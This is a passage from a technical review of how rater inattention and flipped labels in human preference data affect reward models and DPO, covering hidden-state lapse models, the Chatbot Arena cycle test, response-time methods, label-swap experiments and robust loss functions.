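A ceiling below 100% doesn't prove that a rater sometimes chose at random. Zhang simulated a chooser with no separate lapse process, yet the curves fitted to its choices still showed lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* points to another cause, a bias carried over from earlier decisions.

Suppose a rater reads everything but leans three units to the left on half the pairs and three units to the right on the other half, depending on what came before. At a gap of 5, this rater makes 6.0% errors, slightly more than someone with a 10% lapse rate. At a gap of 8, the error rate falls to 0.3%. If the data include the order of the labels, researchers can also add the previous choice to the fitted curve as a predictor.

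Pooling people with different sensitivities has a similar effect. In an experiment that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their fitted slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difficulty. At the largest gap, three steps, the lowest slope predicts errors on 21% of judgements and the highest predicts almost none. If a single curve with a lapse term were fitted to everyone, the lapse term would absorb some of the less sensitive people's errors.

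### Lapses that come in stretches

The lapse formula assumes that each label has the same chance of being a lapse, whether or not the previous label was one. But a tired rater may read carefully for an hour and then label the next forty pairs without reading them.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested the assumption on mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. Their model has several hidden states, each with its own choice curve, which can depend on the pattern's contrast, a side preference, the previous choice and the side of the previous pattern. After every trial, the mouse stays in its state or moves to another with a fixed probability. The ordinary lapse model is the special case with two states, "engaged" and "lapse", in which the chance of lapsing on the next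 trial doesn't depend on the current state.

A model with three states predicted new choices better than the ordinary lapse model in all 37 mice, with accuracy 2.8% higher on average. Mice were engaged in one state and usually strongly biased to the left or right in the other two. One example mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and on 60% and 58% in its two biased states. The estimated chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so a state typically lasted about 17 to 50 trials.

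*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* later studied 123 mice and settled on a model with four states, two engaged and two disengaged. In this model, the chance of switching states also depends on recent choices, rewards and where the patterns appeared. If raters are similar, their recent ratings could help predict when their attention will lapse.

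Ashwood and colleagues also showed that a model with long-lasting states can produce exactly the same choice curve as one with independent lapses. The curve shows the average amount of inattention but not its timing, so researchers need to keep the labels in their original order.

The timing of lapses affects which labels a developer can keep. Suppose a rater is inattentive for 10% of a session and the developer places a known-answer pair with a gap of 5 after every ten ordinary ones. If the rater gets two of four consecutive checks wrong, and was either attentive or inattentive throughout that stretch, the odds of inattention are about 157 to 1. The developer can drop the whole stretch and keep the rest. If lapses are instead independent, an error on a check is good evidence that the rater lapsed on that check, but no evidence about the ordinary pairs around it.

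Ashwood and colleagues also found multiple strategies in data from a human perceptual experiment, but their approach would be harder to apply to preference labels. Each mouse contributed at least 3,000 trials, while the 227 raters behind MultiPref averaged fewer than 200 labels each. The gap between the two responses was also unknown for most of the raters' pairs, so a disagreement with the expected answer would be much weaker evidence of inattention.

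### Attention that varies between pairs

Xing's model, mentioned earlier for its distinction between close pairs and hidden differences, gives each pair its own sensitivity and its own default. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

log-odds = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the gap the rater would see after considering everything relevant. The default η includes any pull from layout, position or habit. The attention multiplier β is zero if the rater learns nothing about the gap.

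The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people choose how much to find out before deciding, and information has a cost. In that theory β is one divided by the cost, so the rater is less sensitive to differences that take more effort to check. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory, because deriving it exactly requires further conditions.

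A close pair with Δ = 0.4 and β = 1 and a pair with a hidden difference, with Δ = 4 and β = 0.1, both produce a 60% majority for the better response, so Bradley-Terry assigns both a gap of 0.4.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. For small values of βΔ, the number of labels needed to identify the better response grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²). At a gap of 4, a single attentive rater picks the better response 98% of the time. If β falls to 0.1, it takes nearly 70 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time. When β is close to zero, another label adds almost no information, even though an even split normally suggests that the answer is uncertain and another label would be useful. The developer would do better to help raters see the difference between the responses.

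**Correct majorities can still lead to the wrong ranking.** Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The better response wins the majority in every pair, but raters' attention differs between pairs. One choice of numbers gives these results:

| Pair | True gap | β | Share choosing the better response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 |
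| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |

This could happen if B is a copy of C with one glaring mistake corrected, while A is a differently written answer whose advantages take time to check. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives A, B and C values of 0.98, 1.11 and 0. It ranks B above A, although 60% of raters preferred A to B.

The fit combines two estimates of the difference between A and B. The direct comparison puts A ahead by 0.4. In the comparisons with C, A is ahead of C by 0.4 and B by 2.0, which puts B ahead of A by 1.6. When the log-odds are small, the fit gives the direct estimate a weight of two thirds and the indirect one a weight of one third, but the indirect estimate is four times as large, so B ranks above A. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't change the ranking.

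**Labels alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults.** Xing's proof is short. Take any observed log-odds for each pair, any set of reward values and any attention multipliers. Then set the default for each pair to

η = observed log-odds − βΔ.

The model now fits the labels perfectly with any reward values. Even a ranking that puts C first would fit the table above if the defaults are large enough to account for raters repeatedly choosing the other responses.

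Ruling out defaults removes only some of the ambiguity. Any rewards that rank each pair as the majority did will still fit the data, because β can be adjusted to make up the difference. In the example, A's value could be 100 instead of 2 if raters attended correspondingly less to its advantage. Training a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove the remaining ambiguity.

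The result applies when β and η can take any value for each pair. It doesn't rule out the curve fitting described above, which assumes one slope and one lapse rate for many pairs and obtains the gaps separately. Showing the responses in both orders also reveals the part of η that comes from position. The part that comes from, say, a liking for neat headings stays with the response in either position, and a reward model can represent it perfectly as extra value, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the rewards are right.

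### The Chatbot Arena test

If attention varies as in the three-response example, direct and indirect comparisons should disagree by more than sampling error. Xing looked for this in public data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, receive responses from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset contains 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

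Xing divided the observed log-odds into a part that fits a single score per model and a remainder that forms cycles. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some cycles arise by chance, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, simulated new votes from it 2,000 times and measured the cyclic part each time. The simulated cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. The p-value was 0.008, so a single score per model is very unlikely to explain the votes.

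The misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per vote before correcting for sampling noise and 0.001 after. It is also somewhat sensitive to the treatment of ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the p-value to 0.06.

The test doesn't show that inattention caused the misfit, because mixed tastes can produce cycles even if everyone reads every word. Suppose a third of users firmly rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent those majorities.

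Mixing questions can have the same effect. One model may be better at programming and another at poetry, and the mix of questions may differ between pairs of models. Xing acknowledges that pooling over users and questions could explain the cycles, and describes the result as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it. The pooling also limits what the test implies for reward models. Chatbot Arena gives each model one score, whereas a reward model scores each response to each prompt, so it can easily represent a model that is good at code and bad at poems.

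Even lapses at a constant rate produce slight cycles, because they shrink large log-odds more than small ones. The effect is probably too small to matter here. If the true log-odds are 0.9 for each of two steps and 1.8 for the direct comparison, a 10% lapse rate makes the observed direct log-odds differ from the sum of the two observed steps by less than 0.07.

An experiment could test whether the cycles come from inattention or mixed tastes by asking the same people to compare the same three responses twice, once as usual and once with the important differences pointed out. Cycles caused by inattention should become less common the second time, while most of those caused by mixed tastes should remain.

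### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a response time carries more information about the size of the gap than a single label does. In the experiment with tilted bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing calculates that a label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time.

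*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this relationship to train reward models. It starts from a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier at +a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at rate r, which depends on the difference in value. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2ar), so the choices follow Bradley-Terry with gap Δ = 2ar. The average decision time is a·tanh(ar)/r, or a² if the options are equally good.

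Set a to 1, and record the choice Y as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The average of Y is tanh(r) and the average decision time T is tanh(r)/r, so dividing one by the other gives the drift:

r = average of Y / average of T.

The label average hardly changes once nearly everyone picks the same response, but the average time keeps falling. The table compares the two methods for repeated judgements of a single pair, using the paper's variance formulas.

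| Reward gap Δ | Correct choices | Average decision time | Labels needed without times, for each label with a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 15 |

The advantage is therefore small on close pairs and large on clear ones. For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the usual method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially.

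In practice, most pairs have a single label, so nobody can average Y and T pair by pair. Sawarni and colleagues first train a rough reward model r₀ in the usual way and a second model t that predicts the average decision time. They then train the final reward model r to minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)².

The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual and predicted times, to make the result less sensitive to errors in the two preliminary models. Small errors in r₀ and t affect the final model only through their squares and products, so halving both errors cuts their effect to about a quarter.

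The new loss gave more accurate rewards than the usual one in all three sets of experiments, including one with a public dataset of generated images. But the researchers simulated all the choices and response times from the diffusion model, so the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They don't test whether people who compare long responses behave this way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relies on the same assumption. It proves that a model can't always adapt to a new type of person from example labels alone, and that adding response times under a diffusion model removes this limitation.

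Judging a single label by its speed can make a careless click look like a strong preference. Over many labels on the same pair, however, random answers add nothing on average to the total of Y, and if they take almost no time, they add little to the total of T. The lapse rate then cancels out of the ratio. If lapses take as long as ordinary decisions, a 10% lapse rate lowers an estimated gap of 5 to 4.5, whereas using the labels alone gives an estimate of 2.8. Leaving a pair open during a coffee break distorts the estimate more, because long times shrink it.

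Reading time is probably the larger obstacle. The diffusion model describes only the decision, so researchers have to subtract the time spent taking in the options. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in this subtraction matter little. But with two long responses, reading may take a minute or more and vary with the text and the rater. In the bar experiment, the times for an even pair and the clearest pair differed by only 0.8 seconds.

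*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses real response times on MultiPref. The method makes weaker assumptions than the diffusion model. It compares times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from the same rater, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

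On MultiPref, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the interface may explain this, since the recorded time included the time raters spent grading several qualities and justifying their choices. Raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight did a little better, gaining 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, but that gain could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

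Agreement among the four raters of each pair worked best, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. It also reached Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but a developer who normally collects one label per pair would have to pay for three more. Agreement doesn't solve the problem of hidden differences, because raters who all miss the same flaw will split evenly or agree on the wrong response.

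## What lapses do to a reward model trained in the usual way

Screening never catches every lapse, so some remain in the data when a developer trains with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. These lapses do more harm when the model has to generalise from few labels, or when raters lapse more on some kinds of content than on others. The apparent harm also depends on what is measured, because lapses that are far too rare to lower a model's accuracy still shrink the reward gaps it learns.

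### With unlimited data

Suppose first that the developer has unlimited labels for every pair and a model flexible enough to fit each pair exactly. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, a method for training on noisy labels, prove that if labels flip at a uniform rate ε below one half, the best fit under the DPO loss is

fitted probability = p + (1 − 2p)ε,

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability without flips. This is the flip formula from the first section with its terms rearranged, so the model simply reproduces the flips in its predictions. The same result holds for a separate reward model, which has the same loss.

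Lapses move every preference probability towards one half, and they move extreme probabilities furthest. With 5% of labels flipped, which is equivalent to a 10% lapse rate, 99% becomes 94.1% and 70% becomes 68%. The corresponding reward gaps shrink from 4.60 to 2.77, a loss of 40%, and from 0.85 to 0.75, a loss of 11%.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 5% flips | Fitted gap, 16% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
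|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.62 | 0.83 |

Lapses don't push any preference probability across one half, so the model still prefers the better response in every pair. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward gap, Δ. In the formula behind DPO, with β set to 1, training should multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(Δ). A gap of 4.60 gives a factor of 99, but the fitted gap of 2.77 gives only 16, so the worse response remains about six times as likely, relative to the better one, as it should be. Lowering β would restore the large gap but exaggerate the small ones.

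### With few labels and a model that must generalise

Most pairs in real data have a single label, so the reward model has to generalize across pairs, and unequal shrinkage can then reverse a ranking. Suppose a factual error lowers a response's value by 5, and each pleasant touch, such as a well-chosen example, raises it by 1. The training pairs differ in either one error or one touch, and 5% of the labels are flipped. A model that adds up these features learns that an error lowers the value by 2.82 and a touch raises it by 0.89. It ranks every training pair correctly, but it scores a response with one error and four touches 0.72 above a plain correct response, although the true value is 1 lower.

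In a less flexible model, lapses on clear pairs also distort the estimates for close ones. In the earlier example of a curve with no lapse term, a 10% lapse rate lowered the fitted slope from 1 to 0.69. That curve would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.69, whereas a fully flexible model would estimate it as 0.89.

Errors on clear pairs have this much influence because of the gradient, which determines how far each label moves the model's parameters. Liang and colleagues point out that the DPO loss weights each label by

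σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ),

which is largest when the label contradicts the model. At a fitted gap of 5, a label for the better response has a weight of 0.0067 and a label for the worse one has a weight of 0.9933, about 148 times as much. Without flips this is harmless, because wrong labels are also 148 times rarer and the two pulls cancel out. With 5% flips, 5.6% of the labels are wrong, and together they pull almost nine times as hard as the correct ones. The fitted gap falls until the pulls balance at 2.82.

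When a feature appears in only a few training pairs, random flips can also teach the model the wrong preference about it. If only five pairs involve legal citations, for example, flips will reverse at least three of the five labels about once in 860 such cases. That is rare for any one feature, but a large dataset covers thousands of features.

### Lapses that are more common on some content

So far we have assumed that the flip rate is the same for every pair. But raters probably lapse more on long responses, and uneven lapses can distort the ranking even with unlimited data.

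Suppose a good long response is worth 3, a short one 2 and a poor long one 0. Raters compare each of the better responses with the poor one, and they lapse on 20% of the comparisons between the long responses but never on the others. The reward model learns a gap over the poor response of 1.83 for the good long response and 2.00 for the short one, so it ranks the short response first. If raters lapsed 20% of the time on both comparisons, the gaps would be 1.83 and 1.42, and the ranking would be right. Xing's example in the previous section produced a wrong ranking in much the same way, because attention varied between pairs.

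Lapses that follow a shortcut are worse. If raters lapse 20% of the time and always pick the longer response when they do, they will choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and the model will learn a bonus of 0.41 for length.

Xu and colleagues simulate uneven errors by calculating a flip probability for each pair from its features and reversing the label whenever that probability exceeds a threshold. This is harsher than coin-toss lapses because it can reverse every label on a certain kind of content, which teaches the model the opposite preference. Coin-toss lapses reverse at most half the labels on any kind of content, so at worst they hide which response is better.

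### Swapping labels on purpose

Researchers usually measure the harm by swapping some labels, training a model on the result and comparing it with a model trained on the original data. Wu did this with 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's HH data, swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. At each rate, Wu trained an 86-million-parameter reward model five times and a 2-billion-parameter one three times, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

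The average reward margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger, which correspond to lapse rates of about 33% and 65%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table shows the smaller model's results.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent lapse rate | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
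| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

At 10% swaps, the model ranked about one test pair in nine differently. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Even so, a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the swaps' effect.

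The results partly fit the ideal case. As the swap rate rose, the model made fewer confident correct predictions but no more confident wrong ones, as it would if gaps shrank without reversing. The larger model's margin is harder to explain, because with unlimited data 25% flips are enough to halve any gap, so shrinkage alone can't produce a figure of 32.6%. Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results.

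Besides shrinking the gaps, the swaps weakened the evidence about quality, and the model relied more on response length, a surface feature. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, the scores were close to zero, but longer responses still tended to score higher.

Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models still chose good responses. A language model wrote 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 (best-of-N selection). A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. By that model's scores, selection gained 0.335 with undamaged labels, less as the swap rate rose, and almost nothing at 50%. Yet every damaged model gave its own choices higher scores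 as the number of candidates grew, so its own scores did not reveal the problem.

The loss at 50% is expected, because those labels are pure noise. The judge was trained on the same HH labels as the models it judged, so the test measures how far the swaps moved a model's choices from the original model's. That isn't quite the same as how much worse people would find them.

### Swapping only clear or only close pairs

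Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently after the large-margin swaps and 40% after the small-margin swaps.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide much of what a reward model learns. The gradient partly supports this. Once the fitted reward gap on a clear pair reaches 5, a correct label there produces a gradient only about one seventy-fifth as large as a label on an even pair does. Close pairs then supply most of the remaining corrections, and reversing all their labels makes those corrections consistently wrong.

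This explanation is incomplete, because a reversed label on a clear pair produces a gradient close to the maximum. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing every label at a gap of 0.2 lowers the share of labels favoring the better response from 55% to 45%, but at a gap of 5 it lowers that share from 99.3% to 0.7%. Reversing labels on clear pairs should therefore do far more harm. The result may depend on how Wu calculated the margins used to sort the pairs, which the method description doesn't specify. It would be unwise to rely on the result until someone replicates it.

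Neither targeted swap imitates lapses. Both reverse every label in one group and none elsewhere, whereas coin-toss lapses affect clear and close pairs alike and leave half the affected labels correct. The random swaps are a much better imitation, but even the lowest rate, 10%, corresponds to a 20% lapse rate, twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed.

### Why other experiments report more or less harm

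Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points. They used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. They used a larger "gold" reward model to supply the correct labels and to measure how often the trained model beat its starting point.

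The 30-point drop in win rate applies only to very noisy data. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowers the win rate by less than ten points when noise is below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it is above 40%. The trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

This pattern is expected when the number of labels is fixed. On a close pair, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the majority for the better response by 1 − 2ε, so detecting that majority takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The multiple is 1.6 at 10% flips, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A large dataset can fairly easily supply the extra labels needed at low flip rates, but at 50% no number of labels is enough.

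Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with Bradley-Terry noise and with normally distributed errors in the gold scores. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. Lapses could still be worse than the noise Bradley-Terry assumes, because win rate measures only which response is better and can easily miss lost information about how much better it is. The experiments also tested each kind of noise separately, whereas in real data lapses come on top of logistic noise.

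Dropping pairs of responses that the gold model scored similarly improved the results under Bradley-Terry noise and normally distributed errors, but not under random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A developer with real data couldn't use this filter because they wouldn't have the gold model's scores. Stronger regularisation generally didn't help with any of the three kinds of noise.

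*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports the more reassuring result that flipped labels have little effect on a reward model's accuracy until they make up 30% to 40% of the data. The study trained four reward models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on each of four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy.

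These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that kept 78.9% of it would be 55% accurate and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 95.4% would be 67% accurate. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH data, where smaller models kept 89% or 90%, so larger models aren't always more robust, although Wu's results might suggest they are.

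Shen and colleagues explain the stability the same way the theorem in *ROPO* does. Flips moved the predicted probabilities towards one half but mostly left them on the correct side. On one dataset, the models also became better calibrated. With 30% flips, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. But a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated on randomly ordered pairs, so better calibration doesn't show that the flips did no harm.

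*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness on the original RewardBench test. The average score was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%. The last score is close to chance, so the labels were probably replaced at random rather than reversed. That would make these percentages lapse rates, with only 37.5% of labels flipped in the 75% condition. Differences between categories probably mean little, although the paper suggests that reasoning tasks suffer more than safety tasks. The reasoning score was 0.722 with 25% random labels, 0.724 with 75% and still 0.668 with 100%.

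| Source | Trained model | Measure | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Reward models, 86 million and 2 billion parameters | Average margin | Halved at 16.3% and 32.6% flips |
| Wu | The smaller reward model | Accuracy | Down 0.9 points at 10% flips, 4.5 at 30% |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models, 350 million to 7 billion | Share of peak accuracy | 78.9% to 95.4% kept at 30% flips |
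| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Reward model | RewardBench score | 0.804 at the equivalent of 12.5% flips, 0.722 at 37.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Language model, 770 million | Win rate | Under 10 points lost per 10 points of noise below 30%; 20 to 30 above 40% |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies use different measures and ranges of noise. Margins fall at low flip rates, while accuracy and win rate hold up until the flip rate approaches one half. Gao and colleagues also started with error-free labels from the gold model, whereas Wu swapped some labels in human data that already contained errors. Wu puts the existing noise at 10% to 15%, because HH raters and researchers agreed on about 63% of pairs. By the earlier agreement formula, 63% agreement is consistent with any flip rate up to about 25%, depending on how close in quality the two responses in each pair are.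 The remaining differences could come from the datasets, the model sizes or the step from reward model to language model, but the experiments vary too many of these at once to tell which.

### Noise that researchers add to imitate people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human raters with language models so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. It combines 13 simulated raters. To imitate people's inconsistency in their own judgments, it randomly flips 25% of the labels used for training, which is equivalent to deciding half of them by coin toss.

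A single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, 65% against 66%. But its labels were too consistent. With human labels, optimizing a language model too hard for reward eventually makes its responses worse, and the simulator reproduced this only when its labels varied more. The 25% flip rate made the simulator behave realistically, but it isn't a measure of how often people lapse. The random flips may also have stood in for other human errors.

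Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, show one way human errors can differ from random flips. They trained simulated walking figures either on human labels or on error-free labels calculated from the true reward. Each human label was the majority judgement of fifty people. The two kinds of label worked about equally well until the last round of feedback, after which the figures trained on human labels fell behind. On the standing task, those figures then earned 61% of the reward achieved by training directly on the true reward, compared with 96% for figures trained on error-free labels.

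A majority vote over 50 labels removes nearly all independent lapses, so ordinary carelessness can't explain the shortfall. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to judge the later pairs because both movements were close to the target. Body movements are very different from chatbot responses, but the result illustrates that experiments with random flips leave out errors that people share.

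### Reversing labels that look wrong

*RLTHF* (2025) tries to remove errors from human labels, whereas swapping experiments add them. It reversed the labels that a trained reward model contradicted, which made up 25% of the HH data and 20% of a set of summary comparisons. It then used DPO to train language models on the data with the original labels and on the data with reversed labels. Both models beat the starting model, but the one trained on the data with reversed labels improved more on each dataset.

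The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean a quarter of the HH labels were lapses. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, attentive raters would choose the worse response 27% of the time, and a perfect reward model would contradict all those labels. Reversing them might help the language model choose the better response but would also remove the evidence that the responses were close.

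### Lapses in the test labels

Developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data, so the test contains lapses too. If flips are independent of the model's mistakes,

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy.

Suppose every test pair has an obvious winner and 16% of the labels are flipped. A perfect reward model scores 84%, and one that picks the better response 90% of the time scores 77.2%, so a true difference of ten points shrinks to 6.8 points. If both models are scored on the same pairs, telling them apart takes about 2.2 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels.

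Logistic noise also lowers the ceiling on measured accuracy. If every pair has a gap of 2, a perfect model matches 88.1% of attentive raters' labels, and flipping 5% of the labels reduces this to 84.3%. A developer who sees a score of 84% can't tell whether the model still has mistakes to correct. Wu left the test labels unswapped, but they still contain the HH raters' own errors, so the true loss of accuracy at 10% swaps was probably somewhat larger than 0.9 points.

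The formula fails if the model and the raters make the same mistakes. When raters lapse by choosing the longer response, a model that has learned to favour length matches their wrong labels and gets too high a score. Labels from people who carefully check both responses can reveal the error.

If flips are independent, repeated labels are enough for a test set. As calculated earlier, a majority of five raters cuts a 16% flip rate to 3.2%, so a perfect model would score 96.8% instead of 84%. The distortion majority voting causes in training doesn't matter here, because accuracy depends only on which response is better. A developer who can't afford five labels for every training pair may still be able to afford them for a thousand test pairs.

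## Losses that assume one flip rate for all labels

Most training pairs have a single label, so a majority vote can't correct rater lapses. A developer can instead train with a robust loss, which is modified to limit the damage from wrong labels. The simplest robust losses assume that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, as in the flip model from the first section. Researchers have derived several from this assumption, and these losses treat suspicious labels very differently.

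### From the flip model to a loss

Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded choice:

p = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here r is the reward model's score or, in DPO, the reward implied by the language model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log p in both cases, and every loss below works for both.

**The lapse likelihood.** Taking the negative logarithm of the flip model's probability for the recorded choice gives

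lapse likelihood loss = −log( (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) ).

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of responses are random, which implies this loss with ε = 0.05. Xu and colleagues use the same expression for reward models and DPO, but with a separate ε for each pair.

**Label smoothing.** Here ε sits outside the logarithm:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

The smoothed loss counts each label as a vote of 1 − ε for the recorded choice and a vote of ε for the other one. Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in a 2023 note, calling it conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive it as an approximation to the lapse likelihood. The smoothed loss is never smaller than the lapse likelihood loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the lapse likelihood loss is 2.2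 and the smoothed loss is 4.1. The lapse likelihood loss can't exceed −log ε, which is 2.3 in this example, while the smoothed loss has no upper limit.

**The unbiased loss.** Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the ordinary loss on clean labels once the flips average out. Call the corrected loss L(A) when the record says A and L(B) when it says B, and let q be the model's probability for A. If the rater chose A, the record says A with probability 1 − ε, and the same goes for B, so the corrected loss has to satisfy

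(1 − ε) L(A) + ε L(B) = −log q,

(1 − ε) L(B) + ε L(A) = −log(1 − q).

Solving these two equations, and writing p again for the probability of the recorded choice, gives

unbiased loss = ( −(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p) ) / (1 − 2ε).

Nothing in this argument depends on the logarithm. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it also corrects losses that don't assume Bradley-Terry.

Smoothing and the unbiased loss turn out to be opposite corrections. Since log(1 − p) equals log p minus the fitted gap in favour of the recorded choice, both simplify:

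smoothed loss = −log p + ε × gap,

unbiased loss = −log p − ε/(1 − 2ε) × gap.

Smoothing and the unbiased loss are both standard responses to flipped labels, but smoothing penalizes the model for a large gap in favour of the recorded choice, while the unbiased loss rewards it for one.

### How strongly each label pulls

The gradient shows what the losses do with a single label. In each case it is a weight multiplied by a direction that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The weights are

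- ordinary loss: 1 − p
- smoothed loss: 1 − p − ε
- unbiased loss: 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε)
- lapse likelihood: (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ( (1 − 2ε)p + ε ).

The table gives the weights for ε = 0.1, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 20%.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary | Smoothed | Unbiased | Lapse likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.088 |
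| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.025 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.115 | 0.073 |

Only the lapse likelihood discounts a label to which the model gives a very low probability. The last fraction in its formula is the probability, under the model's current predictions, that the label was not a lapse. At p = 0.01, the probability of getting this label without a lapse is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the probability of getting it from a lapse is 0.1, so there is only a 7% chance that the label was not a lapse. The weight peaks at 0.5 when the model gives the label a probability of 0.25, and falls on either side.

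The unbiased loss gives the contradicted label even more weight than the ordinary loss does, and corrects for flips by also raising the weight of the correct labels, which are far more numerous. In the earlier example of a pair with a true gap of 5 and 5% flips, the few wrong labels outweighed the correct ones under the ordinary loss. At the true gap, the lapse likelihood restores the balance by cutting the weight of a wrong label from 0.993 to 0.107, while the unbiased loss raises the weight of a correct label from 0.007 to 0.062. Both leave the fitted gap at 5, but the unbiased loss relies on large opposing pulls cancelling out.

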